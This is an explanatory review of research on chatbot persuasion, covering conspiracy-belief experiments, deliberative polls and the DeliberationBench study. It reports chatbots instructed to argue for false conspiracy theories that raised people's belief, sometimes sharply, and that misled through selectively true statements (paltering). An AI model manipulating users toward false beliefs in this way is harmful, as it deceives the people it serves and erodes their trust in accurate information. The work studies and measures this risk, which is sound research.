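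Very large changes did happen more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading chatbot convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while the debunking chatbot convinced fewer people but led them to abandon their theory more fully. Some of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 has room to fall 40 points but not to rise 40, and because the average starting score was 55, more people probably started high than low.

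Other research gives little reason to think that people reliably recognize false text from AI. *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. It found that people in more recent studies rate AI-written text as more accurate and credible, but are more skeptical of false images and videos. The meta-analysis deals with misinformation, so it can't show whether everyday conversations with chatbots make people's beliefs more accurate overall.

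### Requiring the chatbot to be accurate

The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading chatbot's effect from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed the effect of the chatbot that argued against the theories. This result is exploratory because Costello and colleagues didn't preregister the third experiment, although it repeated the second almost exactly.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the chatbot no longer argued for the theory. It often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85 percent, the chatbot still argued for the theory but was less persuasive.

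The overall averages allow a rough estimate of how much each part mattered. If x is the average effect when the chatbot did as it was told, then

0.85x + 0.15 × (−14.4) = 4.6

which gives an x of about 8 points. So the effect fell from about 12 points to 8 because accurate arguments were weaker, and from 8 to 4.6 because some of the chatbots changed sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the chatbots that changed sides, but by this estimate the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The estimate is only approximate, since the chatbot probably changed sides on the theories that were hardest to defend with facts.

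An 8-point effect from mostly accurate claims is still substantial. It fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive. False claims can help a chatbot argue for a false theory when it runs out of true ones, but it can be quite persuasive without them.

### Corrections and social media posts

Before they left, everyone who had talked with a misleading chatbot read that it might have used false or made-up information. They then talked with a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim.

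In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. The first chatbot raised that confidence to 99 percent, and the correction then lowered it to 10 percent.

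The reversal shows that people hadn't become attached to their new belief within a few minutes. It is weaker evidence of what would happen outside the experiment, where months might pass before anyone corrected them, if anyone did. The correction combined an admission that the chatbot had instructions to mislead with a rebuttal of its claims, so participants might have dropped much of their new belief on learning about the instructions alone. The researchers didn't survey them again later, so it is unclear whether belief stayed below its original level.

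In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a correction, and their belief in the theory stayed lower afterward. This is some evidence that the case against the theories rested on claims that held up when another chatbot checked them.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models rated whether each post supported or opposed the theory. On this measure, the chatbots had a clearly larger effect when they argued for the truth. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would publicly support it rose by less than 9 points,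 and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini had no detectable effect.

People may privately believe something but worry that posting it would hurt their reputation if they turned out to be wrong. Even among participants whose belief hadn't moved toward the chatbot's position, those who had heard the case against their theory changed their posts more. But nobody would see these posts, and people may be less careful on a real account. The result also shows that researchers who measure only public statements could miss a large change in belief.

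### True statements, false impressions

A chatbot can lead people to a false conclusion without making a false statement. Suppose it tells Dana that the company that runs the cameras for the driving charge donated to the mayor's campaign, and that the council chose the company at a meeting closed to the public. Both statements are true, and Dana concludes that the mayor sold the contract. The chatbot didn't mention that the company donated the same amount to the mayor's opponent, or that the law requires the council to open all bids in private.

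Researchers call this *paltering*, and Costello and colleagues found signs of it. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on average, and it still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, although the theories were usually false.

Tests of factual knowledge can miss the same problem. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people remembered facts after reading historical summaries written by AI or by humans. Readers of the AI summaries did better, even when the summaries were politically biased. They had learned something, but a test of how many facts they remembered couldn't show whether those facts gave a fair picture of the event. Other experiments have found that AI accounts of history can change readers' opinions through framing alone, even when every fact is accurate.

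The same caution applies to the finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people learned as much from a chatbot arguing for one side as from the default version, because those who talked to the one-sided chatbot may have learned mostly facts that supported its side. A better test of Dana's knowledge would score the two sides separately. Of the ten facts about the driving charge, six are in favor and four against. If she knows five of them after a conversation, all five might be in favor, or three might be in favor and two against. Her total score is the same either way, so only separate scores would show that in the first case she knows just one side. Researchers have to choose the facts before they see the conversations, or they may test only what the chatbot happened to mention.

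People can also become more accurate about particular claims without getting better at judging new ones without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they decided whether news headlines and images were real or fake and discussed their decisions with an AI system. The conversations reduced belief in false items but didn't make people better at spotting fakes on their own in the long run. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small improvement.

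### Questions without an answer key

Nobody can compute a Brier score for whether the city should charge drivers. Two people can agree on how many cars a charge would keep out of the center, what the buses would cost and how many night-shift workers would have to pay, and still disagree about whether the charge would be fair. If a chatbot moves one of them from 40 to 50, no answer key can show whether that was an improvement.

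Researchers can still test the factual beliefs behind an opinion. If Dana's support rises because she now correctly believes that the money will pay for buses, her new opinion at least rests on better information. If it rises while her factual beliefs stay the same or get worse, learning is a less likely explanation. This check is incomplete because she may also have changed how much she values buses compared with the cost to drivers, and that change might or might not result from careful thought.

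Some factual questions can't be answered yet. For example, no one will know whether the charge cuts traffic by a tenth in its first year until that year is over. Researchers could record the probabilities people give after the conversation and score them once the answer is known. They would need many such questions, because a person who says 80 percent and turns out to be wrong may still have made a sensible judgment.

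Some factual questions have no settled answer. The conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues included the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about. The researchers treated conspiracy theories in general as claims with little evidence, but acknowledged that some are true. Because 91 percent of the theories in the experiments were clearly false, a few disputed ones would hardly change the averages. On ordinary political topics, a larger share of the questions would be disputed, and people who moved toward the truth would score worse whenever the answer key was wrong.

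### Does the unaided path matter when the truth is known?

If a chatbot raises average discernment in Dana's city from 20 to 35, the comparison group may reach 35 within six months without the chatbot, or may stay at 20 permanently.

The difference arguably doesn't matter in such a case. Suppose Dana wrongly believes that ambulances will have to pay the charge, and a chatbot corrects her. She is better off knowing the truth, whether she would have found out on her own in the spring or never. On this view, researchers should judge beliefs about who has to pay by their accuracy, and worry about the unaided path mainly for questions such as whether the charge is fair.

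This is a strong argument for correcting a particular mistake, but a weaker reason to ignore how people came to correct it. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot was randomly assigned a side, and people moved about as far toward a false theory as away from it. If they had known the side was random, they should on average have ended up where they started, because the chatbot's side would have been no evidence of whether the theory was true. The participants who became more accurate did so mostly because they happened to get a chatbot that argued against the false theory.

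Costello and colleagues found that belief moved more among participants who trusted AI, whether the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory or against it, and less among people who used AI often. *Just the Facts*, also by Costello and colleagues, combined three experiments with 2,594 people in which chatbots only argued against conspiracy theories. Each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with an effect about 2 points larger. The same trust would make people more vulnerable to a chatbot with the opposite instructions, so this result alone doesn't show that trusting AI is beneficial.

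Participants' impressions of the chatbots were not a reliable warning either. In the first experiment with chatbots on both sides, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5) and said the chatbots arguing for the theories gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after the chatbot had misled them. A combined analysis of all four experiments found the opposite, with better ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories, and it is not clear why the results conflict. The misleading chatbots persuaded people in both analyses, even when they were rated worse.

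Someone who relies on a chatbot can therefore become more accurate without being any better protected against the next chatbot. If Dana asks about a new rumor next year, whether she ends up closer to the truth will depend largely on how the developer built the chatbot and what instructions it has. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for a false theory, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions, raised belief by 23 points.

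## Can deliberative polls show what people would think on reflection?

There is no answer key for whether Dana's city should charge drivers, but residents might reach different conclusions if they knew more about the charge and had seriously considered the other side. Deliberative polls are designed to show what they would conclude. They often produce large changes of opinion, but in a large American poll with a control group, most of the changes had disappeared ten months later.

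### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method, which he and his colleagues first used in Manchester, England, in 1994. One of the best-documented examples is America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

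The organizers start with a random sample of the public. For America in One Room, the research organization NORC recruited 526 registered voters from around the country. The voters first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), then received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked these materials for balance and accuracy.

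In Dallas, the organizers randomly divided the participants into groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators led each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing their own opinions. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts with differing views, and could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers. Nobody had to vote or reach a consensus. On the last day, all but three participants completed a confidential questionnaire in which they rated the same proposals again. A control group of 844 voters answered both surveys but didn't get the materials or attend the event.

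If the participants in a deliberative poll resemble the public at the start, their final answers estimate what the public would say after a similar weekend of deliberation. If the weekend is also a fair version of careful reflection, those answers estimate what the public would think on reflection.

Researchers can partly check the first step. In Manchester, they interviewed 869 people about crime, and 301 of them came to the event. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, compared those who came with those who didn't and found significant differences on only 14 of 102 questions. Most of the differences were small, though on several questions about law and politics the participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer. The comparison can't show whether people who will give up a weekend to discuss crime change their minds more easily than other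 people.

### What changed in Dallas

Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided the two parties. The table shows the average ratings for four of them before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
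| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

The parties moved closer together on all four issues, and on each one they moved in the same direction. Both became more favorable to refugees and the trade agreement, and less favorable to the minimum wage and the bond. Among Democrats, support for the bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

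The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 divisive proposals. On 20 proposals, they moved significantly closer relative to the control group or ended up on the same side. The control group's opinions barely changed. One exception was the Green New Deal, a plan for investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, where the distance between the parties grew slightly from 4.59 to 4.98 points.

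Participants also came to feel warmer toward the other party. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

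| Participants' average score | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score moved 0.27 points during the weekend and then moved back 0.18, or two thirds of the way. The remaining 0.09 points were too close to the control group's own change over those months to count as an effect. So most of the change in policy opinions was temporary, and the gap between the participants and the control group closed mainly because the participants moved back. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary by the Stanford research center CDDRL, states that the remaining difference from the control group was still significant. That contradicts the paper, which concludes that the long-term effects on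 policy opinions appear to "wash out" in that comparison.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't defeat the purpose of the poll, which is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have just engaged with competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. This is a reasonable answer for a government that wants policy advice, but the later change in views is more of a problem for someone who wants to know where people's beliefs would settle, because the participants didn't settle on the conclusions they had reached in Dallas.

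Participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's a year later. In October 2020, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Because this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the groups before the event, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted votes from people's earlier characteristics and opinions, including their opinions of Biden and Trump. The model's predictions were about right for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden among those who started with policy scores between 3 and 5. The weekend may therefore have redirected some people's votes, even though most of its effect on policy opinions faded. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more politically engaged, which affected how they voted.

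An earlier poll found effects on policy views that lasted at least two months. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analyzed Europolis, which brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels for three days in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. A control group of 729 people answered surveys in April and August, before and after the event.

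On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' support for immigration rose from 5.47 in April to 5.64 at the end of the event and 5.79 in August. The control group's barely changed, from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants' support for strong climate measures rose from 5.87 to 6.65, then fell to 6.32, while the control group's rose from 5.56 to 5.80. The effect on climate shrank partly because participants moved back toward their earlier views and partly because the control group's support also rose. After adjusting for people's characteristics and starting opinions, Sanders estimates that the event raised participants' August scores by 0.38 points on immigration and 0.37 on climate.

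The effects also remained when Sanders weighted the participants to match the control group in gender, education and interest in politics. But two months is a short follow-up, and these effects might also have faded by ten months.

### Did people change their minds because they learned?

The Manchester participants did learn about the topic. On average, they answered 52.0 percent of seven factual questions correctly before the event and 61.7 percent afterwards. Scores improved on the questions about the legal system but not on the general questions about British politics. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe, for example, rose from 50 to 80 percent.

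Their opinions changed too. They became less keen on harsh sentences and more protective of defendants' rights. Terry Kirby reported in The Independent that the share who considered prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. The poll had no control group, but public opinion nationwide is unlikely to have changed this much in a few weeks.

Luskin and colleagues tested whether learning caused the changes of opinion by checking whether the people who had learned most also changed most. They measured learning by participants' final quiz scores rather than by how much their scores improved, because someone who already knew all seven answers could learn a lot over the weekend without improving their score. In four of the five policy areas, people with higher final scores moved further in the direction the whole group was moving. Someone with seven correct answers moved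 further than someone with none, by about 7 to 10 percent of the length of the scale.

But people who knew a lot all along can also get a high final score. They may follow arguments more easily or care more about evidence, which could explain why they changed more. Sanders instead used the improvement in each person's quiz score. Europolis participants' knowledge rose while the control group's hardly did, but people whose knowledge improved more did not change their opinions in any consistent way.

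Sanders also tested whether the changes in opinion came from the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform, or how useful people found the experts, politicians, documents and informal conversations. Of 72 possible links between these explanations and people's opinions, only four were statistically significant and in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce.

Neither study rules out learning as the cause. A quiz of six or seven questions is a crude measure of what people learn in a weekend, and it doesn't measure whether they took in a new argument or saw the issue from someone else's point of view. The polls are good evidence that people learned facts, but weak evidence that those facts changed their opinions.

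It is also unclear which part of the process changes people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. But in Europolis, more than half of the participants' shift on climate happened before they arrived in Brussels. They knew they would be discussing the issue, so they may have read the materials more carefully or started paying attention to the news. Luskin and colleagues count this anticipation as part of the method.

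### Estimating informed opinion from an ordinary survey

A cheaper approach is to estimate statistically how people would answer if they knew more. In 1996, the political scientist Larry Bartels applied it to American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens have used similar methods to study opinions on policy.

To estimate informed opinion, researchers need a survey that asks for people's opinions, tests their knowledge, and records characteristics such as age, income and party. They fit a statistical model that shows how opinions differ between well-informed and poorly informed people with the same characteristics. Then they use the model to predict how each person would answer if they had the highest knowledge score and everything else about them stayed the same. The average of these predictions is their estimate.

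Suppose a survey in Dana's city finds the following average ratings for the driving charge.

| | Share of residents | Share of group that is well informed | Support among well informed | Support among poorly informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 60% | 20% | 40 | 25 |
| Non-drivers | 40% | 50% | 70 | 46 |

Drivers average 28 and non-drivers 58, so the city as a whole averages 40. To simulate an informed city, the researchers give every driver the rating of a well-informed driver, and do the same for non-drivers:

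0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52

Asking only the well-informed residents, who average about 59, is not enough because most of them don't drive. The simulation corrects for this by keeping drivers at 60 percent of the city.

The simulation can only correct for characteristics the survey measured. Well-informed drivers may have read about the charge because they already cared about clean air, which would also make them more likely to support the charge. If the survey didn't ask about clean air, the model would count their support as an effect of their knowledge. Suppose learning the facts would really raise the other drivers' support only from 25 to 30. Informed opinion in the city would then be about 47, and the simulation would have overestimated the effect of information by 5 points.

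Luskin and colleagues point out this weakness and argue that deliberative polls avoid it by giving the same people more information and observing whether their opinions change. But a deliberative poll also gives them a weekend of discussion with strangers, so it can't isolate the effect of information either. The two methods could give different results even if both worked perfectly, because one estimates the effect of knowing more and the other estimates the effect of the whole event.

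### Who decides what is balanced?

The organizers choose the proposals, the briefing materials and the experts, and any of these could steer the result. The Independent, which ran the Manchester poll with the broadcaster Channel 4, drafted the briefing materials and provided the moderators.

For America in One Room, the organizers relied on the advisory committee and on experts from opposing sides to prevent bias. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about the moderators, but participants may not notice if a booklet leaves out an important argument. People who talked with persuasive chatbots were poor judges of the chatbots' accuracy, and a booklet may be no easier to judge.

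Participants moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and right on the economy. This is some evidence against a general political slant in the materials, which would probably have moved them the same way on every topic. It doesn't rule out a slant on a single topic such as immigration, where participants from both parties became more liberal on nearly every divisive proposal. A more direct test would be to have two independent committees each write a booklet, randomly assign each participant to one booklet, and compare the two groups' final views.

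The choice of topic can also affect the results. Europolis participants became more favorable to the European Union itself, even though the event was about immigration and climate change. An earlier EU-wide poll found no such shift. Sanders suggests this may be because participants in that poll discussed whether Turkey should join, which could have drawn attention to the Union's difficulties.

### Group pressure and persuasive speakers

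Participants may also change their minds to fit in with their group, or because one confident person dominates the discussion. If groups put pressure on their members, each group should move further in the direction it already leaned, and its members should become more alike. Luskin and colleagues looked for both effects in the 20 Manchester groups across five policy areas, for a total of 100 cases. Groups moved further from the middle of the scale in 46 cases, and their members became more alike in 53. Both figures are close to half, so conformity can't explain most of the change.

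Participants tended to move toward their group's average opinion, but some of that movement is probably regression to the mean. When Luskin and colleagues separated the influence of each person's starting opinion from that of the group's average, they detected a group influence in only two of the five policy areas.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) ranked participants by how much they favored a proposal and measured how much the ranking changed in two large online deliberative polls about virtual worlds and AI. The ranking should stay the same if everyone simply drifts toward the average, but it should change if people reconsider the issue for themselves, since some supporters should become skeptics and some skeptics supporters. The researchers measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the ranking stays the same and 0 if the new ranking is unrelated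 to the old one.

In the larger poll, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the typical tau was 0.248, compared with 0.296 in a randomly assigned control group of 6,101. The ranking changed more among participants than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions. If one person is more in favor than another in the first survey, the probability that they are still more in favor in the second is (1 + tau)/2, or about 62 percent for participants and 65 percent for the control group. Deliberation therefore reshuffled people's opinions only slightly more than answering the same survey twice did.

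Reshuffling doesn't rule out group pressure either. If one group talks itself into supporting a proposal and another talks itself into opposing it, the overall ranking will change even though everyone has gone along with their own group.

Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said in a 2021 online poll with 617 participants in 116 groups. An AI model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, backed up their point, and introduced new ideas. Support was scored from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor). When a group's average support score was one point higher, its members moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The figure was about 1.2 points among people who hadn't spoken on the topic, so the association doesn't just reflect speakers announcing changes of mind they had already made.

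This link was stronger in groups that did more to back up their statements, but new ideas made no detectable difference. The researchers interpret this as a sign that well-reasoned arguments persuade people. But they instructed the AI model to rate justification only by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid story about one unlucky driver would score well even if it gave a misleading picture of the charge. The study also had no control group and didn't assign arguments to groups at random, so it can't show that the statements caused the changes.

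The results still suggest that a person's final opinion depends partly on which group they join. A group with an average support score of 1.5 would be expected to move 0.8 points further toward the proposal than an otherwise similar group averaging 1. If Dana joined a different group, she might hear different stories and reach a different conclusion.

### Would another sample move the same way?

Differences between groups matter less when a poll averages over many of them. The participants in America in One Room moved 1.17 points on immigration, with a margin of error of about 0.15 points if each person's change were independent of everyone else's. People who spend a weekend in the same group influence one another, so the real margin is larger. If a tenth of the variation in people's changes came from which group they were in, groups of 13 would increase the margin by a factor of

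√(1 + 12 × 0.1) ≈ 1.5

and bring it to about 0.22 points. That is still small compared with a change of 1.17, so another random sample would very likely have moved in the same direction at the same event.

Everyone in Dallas read the same materials and heard the same panels, so a different event might have produced a different result. Recruiting more participants can't solve this problem, but repeating the poll can. Several deliberative polls have covered climate change. Europolis participants became more supportive of strong climate measures. In Dallas, the share of Republicans who opposed the Paris climate agreement fell from 56 to 40 percent, although Democrats became less enthusiastic about requiring zero-emission vehicles. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports on a 2021 poll in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online with an automated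 moderator. Almost all the changes were toward doing more about climate change, though Democrats also became more open to nuclear power. The broad shift toward climate action seems repeatable, even if the results for particular proposals vary.

### What a deliberative poll can stand in for

A deliberative poll estimates a reflective endpoint, the average opinion a group would reach after considering an issue under good conditions. The estimate depends on the materials, the experts and what people know at the time. For example, a poll about the driving charge could produce a different average if it were held before the city announces its discount rather than after.

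The opinions people hold after a deliberative poll are a poor substitute for the ones they would reach unaided in ordinary life. According to *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on small-group discussion, most everyday conversations involve little serious weighing of arguments. In Dallas, the control group's opinions barely moved over the period of the event, and the participants' opinions mostly drifted back after they went home. If a comparison group from Dana's city would average 44 after six months and a deliberative poll would bring residents to 65, then a chatbot that moves people to 65 for good has redirected their beliefs rather than accelerated their learning.

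Researchers can still use the reflective endpoint to judge whether a chatbot moves a group in a good direction, but it's much less useful for judging what happened to one person. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty barely changed, from 3.80 before the event to 3.79 after it on a scale from 1 to 5, but 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time, some of them no doubt by chance. Even if a poll showed that residents would average 65 on reflection, Dana might end up at 30.

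## Do chatbots move opinion in the same direction as deliberation?

On questions without an answer key, researchers can compare how chatbots and deliberative polls change opinion. It is some reassurance about a chatbot's influence if ten minutes with it shifts average opinion in much the same way as a weekend of balanced briefings and discussion. Hewitt and colleagues made this comparison in DeliberationBench, using default assistants, and found that proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. It is less clear how close the match is, and the study offers little evidence that chatbots bring people sooner to views they would have reached anyway.

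### How the benchmark works

The benchmark consists of 65 policy proposals on 12 topics, taken from four deliberative polls in which 2,460 Americans took part between 2019 and 2023. Three America in One Room polls, including the one in Dallas, supplied 29 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. The other 36 come from an online forum that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023 and are about chatbots, including whether they should be as humanlike as possible.

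Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with the model. About three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest chatted about travel as a comparison group.

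In the topic conversations, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could edit or send a prewritten opening message, which asked the chatbot to be their discussion partner while they explored their own views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. They were closer to ordinary use than conversations with a chatbot told to persuade, although people at home may not begin by asking a chatbot to help them explore their views.

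### Average opinions moved in similar directions

After discussing their topic, 44 percent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on AI policy, counting movement in either direction. Some of that change would have happened without the conversation.

Hewitt and colleagues' main analysis compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both US policy (p = 0.02) and AI policy (p = 0.01), so chance alone would rarely produce an association this strong. The association also held within groups that shared a party or had similar opinions at the start.

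The travel group showed no detectable association with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The researchers conclude that discussing the topic produced the match, and that using a chatbot alone did not. They may well be right, but each topic had only about 85 people in the travel group, compared with roughly 255 in the discussion group, so the travel group's averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change on a proposal has a margin of error of about 0.25 points in the discussion group and 0.43 in the travel group. A more direct test would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the discussion group's and compare the difference with the polls.

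The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and if the models did not differ at all, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of at least one result that strong in 12 tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Assuming the same standard deviation, the margin of error for one model's effect on one proposal is about 0.6 points, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

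Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities.

### What a correlation can hide

Suppose a deliberative poll in Dana's city covers three proposals, and residents also discuss them with a chatbot. The table shows how much average support changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Change after deliberation | Change after chatbot |
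|---|---|---|
| Build a parking garage | −1 | +0.1 |
| Ban trucks from the center | 0 | +0.6 |
| Run more night buses | +1 | +1.1 |

The two columns have a perfect correlation of 1, but the chatbot raised support for everything, including the parking garage, which residents turned against when they deliberated.

A correlation misses this because it compares each change with the average change in its own column. The poll's average is 0 and the chatbot's is 0.6. Relative to those averages, the poll's changes are −1, 0 and 1, and the chatbot's are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which is the same pattern at half the size. All three proposals therefore lie exactly on the line

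chatbot change = 0.6 + 0.5 × deliberation change

The *slope*, 0.5, means that each additional point of support from deliberation corresponds to an additional half point from the chatbot. The *intercept*, 0.6, is the chatbot's effect on support for a proposal when deliberation has no effect. A chatbot that had exactly the same effects as deliberation would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

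Researchers should also count how often the chatbot and deliberation move opinion in the same direction. Here, deliberation moved opinion on two proposals, and the chatbot moved it in the same direction on one of them.

That count needs a baseline, because a chatbot can often move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by accident. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives before-and-after averages for 35 of the 36 AI proposals in the benchmark. Among American participants, support rose for 26 of the 35. A chatbot that made people slightly more favorable to every proposal would match the forum's direction on 74 percent of them.

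The correlation even depends on how the organizers word the proposals. If they had asked about running *fewer* night buses, the last row of the table would read −1 and −1.1. Nobody's opinion would be different, but the correlation would drop from 1 to 0.73. Researchers can avoid this by not subtracting the averages. If x stands for the changes after deliberation and y for the changes after the chatbot, they can calculate

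Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

which is about 0.56 with either wording. This number is also lower than 1 because it counts the chatbot's general upward push as a mismatch.

In the text of their paper, Hewitt and colleagues report p-values for the association, but no slope, intercept or count of proposals on which opinion moved the same way. A p-value could be small even if the chatbot moved opinion on many proposals in the opposite direction from deliberation. They have published their data and code, so others can calculate the missing numbers.

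### How much of the benchmark is deliberation?

The changes in the polls are imperfect measurements of what deliberation does. In the 2023 forum on AI, 393 Americans deliberated, and about 240 others answered the same two surveys without taking part. Chang and colleagues found only four proposals on which the two American groups changed by significantly different amounts. One of the four is not in DeliberationBench, which leaves three of the 35, when we would expect one or two by chance alone.

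The people who only answered the surveys also changed their minds, in a pattern partly similar to that of the people who deliberated. Across the 35 proposals, the correlation between the two groups' average changes is about 0.46. It is still about 0.35 without the proposal whose support changed most, which would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them. Support for that proposal fell by 0.97 points among the people who deliberated and by 0.37 among those who didn't, so deliberation accounts for about 0.60 points of the drop.

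Some of the change in the forum therefore came from something both groups experienced, perhaps answering the same questions twice or following the news about AI that fall. If the benchmark includes those changes, a chatbot can match it partly for reasons unrelated to deliberation. The travel group in DeliberationBench is some evidence against this, but its small size limits what it can rule out. Subtracting the change in the forum's control group from the change in its participants would better isolate the effect of deliberation, but the resulting benchmark would be noisier.

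Random noise has the opposite effect. Hewitt and colleagues point out that errors in both sets of averages weaken the measured association, so the true one is probably stronger. Suppose 80 percent of the variation in the polls' changes is real, and 50 percent of the variation in the chatbots' changes. A true correlation of 0.7 would then show up as

0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Noise makes the match look weaker than it is, and influences common to both studies make it look stronger. It is hard to say which effect is larger without the adjusted figures.

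The 65 proposals also provide less evidence than 65 independent tests would. Each participant rated all the proposals in a topic, so a single fact about wind power, for example, could shift several ratings at once.

The comparison is also less exact because the polls and the conversations involved different kinds of people. Of the 968 Americans invited to the 2023 forum, 393 gave up part of a weekend to attend, whereas the chatbot participants had signed up for a short online study. If the two groups started with different opinions or knowledge, the same information could change their opinions by different amounts.

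The polls are also getting old. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon. Opinions about AI may go out of date fastest. Before the 2023 forum, 40 percent of the American participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a forum held only a year later, where participants were already discussing AI agents that carry out tasks for their users.

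### Judging the process instead of the direction

People who disagree about whether taxes should rise will also disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes. Hewitt and colleagues argue that they might still agree on what counts as a fair way to change someone's mind. They consider a deliberative poll a good candidate because it is nonpartisan, it exposes people to facts and arguments they would otherwise miss, and participants change their minds mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse. If a chatbot's influence resembles the poll's, that counts in the chatbot's favor, whichever way opinion moved.

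This argument doesn't require naming the right answer on taxes, but it applies to how the people in the poll changed their minds. The benchmark measures only how far average opinion moved and in which direction, so a chatbot could produce the same shift by inventing a statistic.

Kroner Dale and colleagues accept this point. They note that a chatbot might move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark but also testing whether people come to believe true information and whether the chatbot represents different viewpoints fairly. They also assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. That is plausible, but studies of the Manchester and Europolis polls provided only weak evidence that learning caused the changes.

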